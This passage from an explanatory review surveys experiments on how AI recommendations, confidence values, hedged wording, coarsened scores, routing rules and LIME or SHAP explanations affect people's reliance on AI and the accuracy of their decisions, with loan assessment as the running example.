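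Showing people only the model's answer raised their accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 21%. Adding a sentence with the model's overall accuracy brought the relative gain to 46%. Unlike a confidence value for each answer, this sentence could not help people find the model's mistakes. It could only make them follow the model more often, which improved their accuracy because the model was much better at the task than they were.

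A calculation suggests that nearly all the improvement came from following the answers. Someone who accepts a share *f* of the answers at random, and reverses the rest, scores 0.87*f* + 0.13(1 − *f*). Participants who saw the answer with shaded words accepted 78.7% of the answers and scored 72.5%. Accepting that many at random would have given them 71.2%, so telling correct answers from wrong ones added about one percentage point. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones on all five screens for which Lai and Tan compared the two, but the difference was significant on only two.

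Participants were also easily swayed by information that should not have swayed them. They followed the model more when random words were highlighted than when they saw only its answer. They also followed it more when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate, although a model with that accuracy on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing. The effect of the accuracy statement disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant correct "5 out of 10 times".

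### Compared with the better of the two

Later experiments confirm that people with AI assistance usually do better than people working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Some of the AIs gave confidence values or explanations with their answers, but neither made a significant difference to the results.

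The meta-analysis expresses each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Assisted people outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium-to-large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better on its own, people or the AI. Assisted people outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

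Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The difference was in people's own skill. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments in the meta-analysis also differ in many other ways.

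The results also vary enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. The researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which assisted people beat people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such sign for the comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on their answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found tentative evidence of better results in those that did.

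Models now outperform people on many tasks, so more and more uses of AI fall into the group where people and AI together did worse than the AI alone. Matching the AI alone also gets harder as models improve. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who wrongly rejects 3% of its correct recommendations would have to fix 57% of its errors to match it. The errors that remain are also likely to be hard ones.

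A recommendation can still help the person who receives it. In the meta-analysis, people improved most over their unaided performance when the AI was better at the task than they were. But where the AI is much better, average accuracy is a poor argument for letting a person overrule it. Better arguments are the legal and accountability requirements described earlier, information that the person has and the AI lacks, and the possibility that people catch rare errors with extreme consequences, a reason that Vaccaro and colleagues give. Designers could also assign the person and the AI the parts of the work that each does best. Only three of the 106 experiments tried a fixed division of this kind, and their average result was positive but not significant.

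### Losing "I don't know"

Most of these experiments forced participants to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to choose. A loan officer, for example, can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, to find out how having an AI answer available affects people's use of that option.

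The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. They asked about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because online text rarely mentions such details and language models tend to make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Several stronger models got most of the questions right, though all of them failed on the hardest. The experiments therefore show what people do when a wrong answer is available, but not how often AI misleads people.

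In the first four experiments, participants with AI could ask for its answer on each question. In the last one, the answer appeared automatically, as a recommendation does on a decision screen. Some participants in the last three experiments gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Declined without AI, money at stake | Declined with AI, money at stake |
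|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI displaced correct answers that some people would have given on their own. Experiment 2 also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

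With money at stake, participants asked for the AI's answer less often, and between 14% and 17% of their answers were correct, up from between 7% and 11%. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, even though declining was the better choice for anyone less than 50% sure. In experiment 3, the reported rates imply an average loss of about six cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

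Nobody has yet tested whether people's rate of declining to answer falls as much when the AI is usually right. In that case, answering more often would mostly be an improvement. The danger is in cases where the AI is unreliable but answers anyway, because a bare recommendation looks the same whether or not there are good grounds for it.

### Asking for the person's answer first

Researchers ask people for a first answer to measure reliance, but doing so can also counter anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", their term for designs meant to make people think before accepting the AI's suggestion.

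The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and some of these were also told when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs required people to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Each participant tried two of the designs.

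| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled how often people recovered from the AI's errors, although people still did worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. Total accuracy hardly changed. Three-quarters of the AI's suggestions were correct, so the figures imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. If the same rates held with other AIs, forcing would lower total accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate uses rounded averages, and people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

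These results can't be attributed to answering first in particular, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, and every participant who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation. Participants' ratings were a poor guide to the designs' value, because the more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

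*Who Goes First?* (2022) later compared the two orders in clinical imaging and likewise found that participants relied less on wrong advice when they answered first. Answering first also took more effort, because participants had to reopen an analysis they had finished. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a review of such comparisons, reports that experts who answer first are less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate. It also cites one study that found no difference in accuracy between the two orders. The ChatBench workers, who gave the AI too little weight, had also answered first. But in the brain-teaser experiment described earlier, answering first improved results even though the AI was always right.

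Giving their own answer first protects people less when the AI argues for its choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI coding agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed how often they switched by 53 percentage points. Because both options were defensible, the study shows the agent's influence but not whether it made the decisions better or worse. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

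## What a confidence value adds

If an AI marks one loan file "Reject, 95%" and the next "Reject, 60%", the loan officer has a reason to accept the first recommendation and read the second file closely. This improves decisions only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is higher and the officer does better than the AI on the files where its confidence is low.

### Where the number comes from

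Many models compute a probability for each possible answer before choosing one. A loan model might give default a probability of 0.80 and repayment 0.20, so the system recommends rejection and shows 80% confidence. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, logistic regression, naive Bayes and neural networks with a softmax output (a last step that converts raw scores into numbers that add up to one) all work this way. Engineers can also run several versions of a model on the same case and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

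Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives designers more ways to measure confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used two in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token and rescaled them to add up to one. For short-answer trivia questions, they had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". The extra step is useful because a correct answer can have many wordings, each improbable. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that the probability of generating a particular text may not be what users mean by uncertainty.

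A developer can also put the same question to the model many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers are "default", the confidence is 70%. The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is and display its reply, which requires no access to the model's internals. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence obtained by prompting was less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities.

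### Calibration and sensitivity

To test calibration, researchers sort past cases into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *N* is the number of cases, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and the sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

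Researchers use a different measure for metacognitive sensitivity, the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, counting each tie as half. This share is called the area under the curve (AUC). It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

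Two invented loan models, each right on 80 of 100 applications, show how the measures come apart.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 50 loans marked 82%, 41 right | 50 loans marked 98%, 49 right |
| Less confident half | 50 loans marked 78%, 39 right | 50 loans marked 88%, 31 right |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.13 |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Model X is perfectly calibrated, but an officer who is right 70% of the time should accept everything it recommends and score 80%. Model Y's confidence is too high on half the loans, and an officer who believes its numbers will also accept everything and score 80%. However, an officer who has learned that Model Y is right on only 62% of the loans it marks 88% can follow it on the 50 loans marked 98% and decide the other 50 alone. That gives 49 + 35 = 84 correct decisions out of 100, provided those other loans are no harder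 than usual for the officer.

Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. Platt scaling, for example, uses past cases to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, so "88%" would appear as "62%". This conversion leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged, so it cannot make Model X more useful. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that better sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training.

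Current language models have some sensitivity, but far too little to identify their own errors reliably. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that tests of language models still derive from measures designed for classifiers, such as expected calibration error, and that these tests miss failures in AI agents that must repeatedly judge whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help.

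### How a person should use the number

In the earlier odds calculation, the officer knew only the AI's overall accuracy. A confidence value replaces that with a figure for the case at hand. For example, a person might be 70% sure of answer A while the AI is 80% sure of B. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with and the judgements are independent, the same multiplication gives odds of 7 to 12 for A, so the person should put the probability of B at about 63%. If the AI were only 60% sure of B, that probability would be 39% and the person should keep A. If the AI were 95% sure, it would be 89%. With two options and even priors, the person should therefore choose the answer held with more confidence, as long as both confidence values are calibrated.

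The condition about priors matters in lending, where most applicants repay. If two-thirds do, both percentages already include that fact, and multiplying the odds counts it twice. Dividing by the prior odds of 2 to 1 corrects this. With A as repayment and B as default, the odds become 7 to 24, and the chance of default is 77% instead of 63%. An officer who is 70% sure of repayment has learned almost nothing from the file, while the AI reached 80% for default even though most applicants repay. Shared evidence violates the other condition, independence, and causes the double counting described earlier.

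When the AI's stated confidence is not calibrated, the person should switch to the AI's answer at the stated confidence where the AI's actual accuracy equals their own. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates the best accuracy this rule can achieve from the person's confidence, the AI's accuracy and its sensitivity. For an officer who is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, the formula gives about 85% with an AI that is right on 75% of cases and has an AUC of 0.90. It gives only 80% with an AI that is right on 80% of cases but has Model X's AUC of 0.53. *Beyond Accuracy* calls it an inversion when the less accurate AI is the better assistant, as it is here. Inversions disappear when the person is no better than chance, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time.

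Users depart from the rule for several reasons, the first being that they can misjudge how likely their own answers are to be right. In the step-by-step puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants held on more firmly to answers they were surer of, as the rule requires, but they were fairly confident in first answers that were mostly wrong.

People also weigh the AI's evidence wrongly even when they know how confident they are in their own judgment. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes this with an exponent on the AI's odds, which works like the trust parameter β in Kong and colleagues' model. Dreyfuss and Hoong call an exponent below 1 automation neglect and an exponent above 1 automation bias. Someone with an exponent of one half treats the AI's odds of 4 to 1 as 2 to 1. In the example above, that person would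 still favour A, at 54%.

Confidence values are also ambiguous. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. The paper also discusses an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people were sometimes more accurate when the AI overstated its confidence. This would be expected if people discount the AI's advice too much, but overstating confidence would do harm where they don't.

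### The early finding: better-placed trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each condition. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Some participants saw the AI's answer, while others had to choose between it and their own without seeing it.

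The confidence value improved trust calibration, meaning that people relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. They were more willing to follow it when its confidence was above 80% and less willing when it was below 60%. However, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people knowing too little themselves to make up for the AI's errors. People could tell from a low confidence value when to doubt the AI, but their own answers were no better on those cases. The experiment had nine people per condition, so it could also have missed a modest gain. In a second experiment, explanations did not improve even trust calibration. Bansal and colleagues later used a recommendation with a confidence value as the baseline for testing explanations.

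Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, adapted the same task for 112 online participants, raising the threshold to $100,000 to account for inflation. They chose 56 people from the census data so that all four combinations of sure or unsure participant and sure or unsure model came up equally often. They report that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve performance, and that participants' confidence in their own answers significantly affected joint accuracy. Two experiments on nearly the same task gave different accuracy results, which suggests that the effect is small or depends heavily on the choice of cases. The null result for confidence values in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with either explanation.

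### Varying the AI's accuracy

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of showing confidence. The experiment randomly assigned 135 online workers to see or not see the AI's confidence, and to one of three image classifiers. Each worker sorted 192 noisy pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven", first alone and then with the AI's advice, and was shown the right answer after each picture. Workers who saw the AI's confidence had all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence, while the others saw only the AI's top choice marked.

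| Classifier | Change in the odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Change in the odds of switching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate as people | Not significant | +41% |
| More accurate than people | +14% | −30% |

These are changes in odds, so the effects on accuracy are modest. If 80% of final answers would otherwise have been right, the weak classifier's display would lower that to about 75% and the strong one's would raise it to 82%. With the weak classifier, people who saw confidence changed their answers more often and were right less often. The researchers suspect poor calibration, because the least accurate classifier also had the largest calibration error, but their design can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices as well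 as its confidence. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis adjusted only for how noisy the pictures were, so a few unusually able workers could account for differences of this size.

### Varying sensitivity with accuracy held fixed

*Beyond Accuracy* separates sensitivity from accuracy by simulating the AI. Its 110 participants watched three-second animations of moving dots and named the most common of four colours. In each of 100 trials, they gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's answer and its rating on the same scale. They could then revise before learning the correct colour.

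| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence values were useless, people's final accuracy was about the same as the AI's alone. Greater sensitivity significantly raised their final accuracy and made complementary performance more likely. People also made better decisions with a 55%-accurate AI that had nearly perfect sensitivity than with 66%-accurate AIs that had an AUC of 0.89 or less.

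People used the confidence values well, though imperfectly. Participants paired with the most sensitive 66%-accurate AI scored 78%. They would have scored about 84% if they had followed it whenever it was right and kept their own answer otherwise. But most of the benefit came at levels of sensitivity that language models do not reach on factual questions. At an AUC of 0.76, which is typical of language models on such questions, people gained 14 percentage points from the AI's advice, compared with 10 when the confidence values were useless. Participants also had 100 rounds of immediate feedback to help them learn what the AI's numbers meant, which a loan officer would rarely have.

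### When high confidence accompanies wrong answers

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

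On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which the paper calls calibrated. Accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers. On seven others, the AI was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The remaining five puzzles had the middle confidence label.

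Participants who started with a right answer were more likely to give it up for a wrong suggestion when the AI was highly confident. The study's odds ratio for this error was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. Low confidence in a correct suggestion did more harm, because participants who started with a wrong answer were more likely to keep it and so lost much of the benefit of the AI's help. The odds ratio for keeping a wrong answer was 0.54 with high confidence and 6.29 with low confidence.

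The study's "calibration" is closer to sensitivity, because it measures whether confidence is higher on right answers, and a label such as "highly confident" gives no percentage to compare with accuracy. Every suggestion came with a label, so the 20-point gap is mostly the effect of receiving advice and doesn't show what a confidence value adds. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

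Participants' ratings were more closely related to how certain the AI seemed than to how useful it was. On a four-point scale, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a larger difference than between calibrated advice (2.21) and miscalibrated advice (2.09).

### Confidence in words

A language model's uncertainty usually appears, if at all, in the text of its answer. *U-Lens* (2026) lists its forms, including hedges, statements of confidence, and explanations of what might be unreliable. These phrases need no separate display, but readers give them very uneven weight. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on answers introduced in different ways.

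| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is less likely to be due to chance. If a designer converts a probability of 80% into words, two phrases that look interchangeable could lead users to behave very differently.

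Kim and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI hedges its answers. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For most of the questions, they had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could also follow links or search elsewhere. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". Compared with people who saw no hedges, the first-person group agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from relying less on the AI's wrong answers. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

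The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The gain therefore cannot have come from knowing which answers to doubt. General caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time and people can look things up, but it would make people less accurate or slower when the AI is usually right.

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all older models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates did so with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. Readers' estimates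 also matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did, a difference called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment with 179 people varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' confidence fell when the text began "I am not sure" and rose with longer text, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This analysis was a simulation on existing answers, and it measured how well people judge the AI. It is less clear whether they would make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time and scored slightly below the AI itself. When they chose a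 different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

How people use a long answer also depends on where uncertainty is marked in it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on the relations an answer asserted, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking. Marking the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

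### Showing less of the number

If people misread a probability, a designer can show a coarser version, as traffic-light risk colours do informally. Dreyfuss and Hoong worked out where the boundary between categories should go and tested it on professional loan assessors.

Showing a range instead of the exact score discards information, so it can't improve a perfectly rational officer's decisions and may worsen them, but it can help an officer who weighs the AI wrongly. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 58%, which is enough to justify approval, but an officer who discounts the AI would still reject. If the screen says only "above 50", the officer doesn't know whether the score is 58 or 95 and responds to the average of all such scores, which is high enough for them to approve. The message is true and leads the officer to the decision that the full evidence supports. The paper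 proves that when the designer knows what the officer thinks of a case, there is always a two-way split that leads to better decisions than the full score for an officer who updates wrongly. When the designer doesn't know, the best threshold is approximately the point at which someone with only the AI's score would change their decision, under conditions that Dreyfuss and Hoong consider likely in practice. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, that point is 50%.

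The participants were 150 US loan officers, underwriters and processors, of whom 149 completed the experiment. They had an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 50 real loan applications from the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions. They earned $0.10 for every correct decision and received extensive information about the AI, including its accuracy and the share of applicants who repay.

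| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every applicant would have scored 66%, and following the AI every time would have scored 82%. Showing the full probability did not help significantly. Splitting it at 50 beat showing it in full by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after adjustment for the particular applications, and specialists also decided about 7% faster. Splitting it at the other two thresholds did no better than providing no AI, so simplicity alone cannot explain the gain. Most specialists approved loans only when their own estimate of repayment was above 50%, which suggests that their mistakes came from the estimates.

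"Above 50" means that repayment is more likely than not, which with these payoffs amounts to a recommendation to approve. Experienced specialists therefore decided better with something close to a bare recommendation than with the probability behind it. In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of the file added nothing to the AI's score, so any correct departure from the AI was luck, and a display that discouraged departures was bound to help. The full number should be more useful when people know something the AI doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in a study of online participants who checked facts.

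Given a choice of assistant, 69 specialists asked for the full probability, 45 for a two-way signal and 35 for no AI. Using a statistical model, the researchers also estimated that choosing a threshold for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

### Routing cases by confidence

A confidence value can also determine who decides. Under a routing rule, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and the person decides the rest, so nobody has to interpret the number case by case.

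With Model Y, if the AI decides the 50 loans marked 98% and the officer decides the rest, the total is 84 correct decisions, as before. The officer is right on 70% of those remaining loans, compared with 62% for the AI. If they are harder for the officer too, and the officer gets only 60% of them right, the total falls to 79, and the bank would do better to automate everything. Whether routing helps therefore depends on the person's accuracy on the AI's low-confidence cases, where Zhang and colleagues' participants added little. A bank can measure this before it adopts a rule by having officers decide a sample of low-confidence cases with known outcomes.

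Limited sensitivity also increases the number of cases that routing sends to people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding its doubtful answers would also discard more than half of the correct ones. If a routing rule sent those doubtful cases to staff, the AI would settle fewer than 40 of every 100 cases, and staff would decide over 60, most of which the AI would have got right.

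There is little direct evidence on this kind of routing. The selective-automation rule for the RAVEN puzzles, described earlier, is one example, but nobody has yet worked under it. Google DeepMind researchers included routing by confidence in a fact-checking study. A rule can also pass cases to another model instead of a person. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests starting with a small, cheap language model and turning to a larger one when the small model's confidence is low.

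Dreyfuss and Hoong raise two objections to routing. It cannot be used where a person must make every final decision, and because either the person or the AI decides each case alone, it loses whatever the other could have added. A bank can avoid the first problem by using the score only to decide which employee sees a file. Wells Fargo says its Enhanced Credit Score is an internal tool of this kind, which sends higher-risk applicants to more experienced specialists. Even so, the bank faces a class action alleging that the algorithm violates US fair-lending laws.

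## What explanations of the model add

A 60% confidence score gives the loan officer a reason to doubt a recommendation but doesn't indicate what might be wrong with it. An explanation should help the officer find the problem, as in the earlier example of a chart showing that the model relies on the applicant's postcode.

### How the main kinds are made

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the output towards one answer or another. For a linear model the scores are exact, because each feature contributes its value multiplied by its weight. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so designers need an approximation. LIME, the method from *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the scores by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes.

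Suppose a model gives the beer review "Lovely colour, stale taste" an 80% probability of being negative. LIME works as follows:

1. It records each word in the review as present or absent, whatever form of the text the model itself uses.
2. It makes many copies of the review with randomly chosen words deleted.
3. It runs every copy through the model and notes the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
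5. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words present, using no more than a set number of words.
6. It shows those words to the user, usually in one colour for "negative" and another for "positive".

Six invented outputs show what the linear model picks up.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Lovely colour, stale taste | 0.80 |
| Colour, stale taste | 0.95 |
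| Lovely, stale taste | 0.80 |
| Lovely colour, taste | 0.20 |
| Lovely colour, stale | 0.75 |
| Colour, taste | 0.35 |

If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, this formula reproduces all six:

probability of "negative" = 0.30 − 0.15 × lovely + 0 × colour + 0.60 × stale + 0.05 × taste.

With a limit of two words, the screen would highlight "stale" as evidence for a negative review and "lovely" as evidence against.

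Real models rarely fit a straight line this well, so LIME chooses the linear model with the smallest weighted error:

Σ closeness of the copy × (model's output − linear model's output)².

The remaining error can be large when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose a model gives "not bad" a 20% probability of being negative, "bad" 90%, and both "not" and an empty text 50%. If all four versions count equally, the best linear model gives "not" a weight of −0.35 and "bad" a weight of 0.05. A reader would conclude that "bad" hardly mattered, although the model's output depended on the two words together. The LIME paper suggests estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the user that estimate.

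Designers often use SHAP for tabular data such as loan files. SHAP divides the model's output among the features by averaging what each one adds across many combinations of the others. The result is typically a bar chart like the loan officer's.

A system that explains by similar examples searches the training data for the cases most similar to the current one and shows them with their outcomes. The officer might see three past applicants with a comparable debt burden, two of whom defaulted. Which cases appear depends on how the designer measures similarity, and the model may not have treated those cases as similar.

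To produce a counterfactual explanation, the system tries changes to the input and keeps a small one that reverses the output. It might tell the user, "The recommendation would be 'Approve' if existing repayments were $800 a month". The designer has to rule out changes that make no sense, such as a lower age. An anchor rule instead gives conditions under which the output almost always stays the same, whatever else is in the file, such as "With two missed payments and repayments above 40% of income, the model recommends rejection".

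### Spotting a wrong answer by its reasons

The main hope for explanations is that people will reject a bad answer when they see a bad reason for it. The LIME paper bases this hope on people's knowledge of the subject and gives an example of how this could work. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who saw those words highlighted would suspect that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere.

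That example concerns a fault in the whole model, which a developer can take time to look for across many cases. In the paper's experiments, non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. A loan officer has a harder job because they must decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

A wrong answer can come with sensible reasons. A review might praise a beer for three sentences and then call it undrinkable, and a model that classes the review as positive will highlight real words of praise. The explanation would be accurate, but the answer would be wrong. Conversely, the newsgroup classifier was usually right when it relied on "Posting", so someone who rejected every answer with a silly reason would have rejected many correct ones. Even someone who rightly rejects an answer still needs to know a better one.

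### Explanations on top of a confidence value

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most informative tests of this hope. Bansal and colleagues noted that in eight earlier studies of AI with explanations, including Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI alone did better than people using it. In such studies, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply agreeing with it would improve accuracy little.

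The study included 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each condition, and used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering multiple-choice reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants saw the AI's output while working on each case and learned the right answer immediately afterwards. For the review tasks, they earned $0.05 per correct answer, plus a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

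The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. The study therefore tests what explanations add to a recommendation shown with confidence, rather than to a recommendation alone.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
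| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Relative gain over people alone from recommendation and confidence | About 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Further effect of explaining the AI's answer | Not significant (p = .24) | Not significant (p = .22) | Not significant (p = .64) |

On the beer reviews, people in the main study scored 0.82 alone and 0.89 with the AI's recommendation and confidence value, while the AI alone scored 0.84. People achieved this complementary performance on all three tasks without any explanation. When LIME also highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, people scored 0.88. Given the spread of the scores, the highlights are unlikely to have improved performance on this task by even one percentage point.

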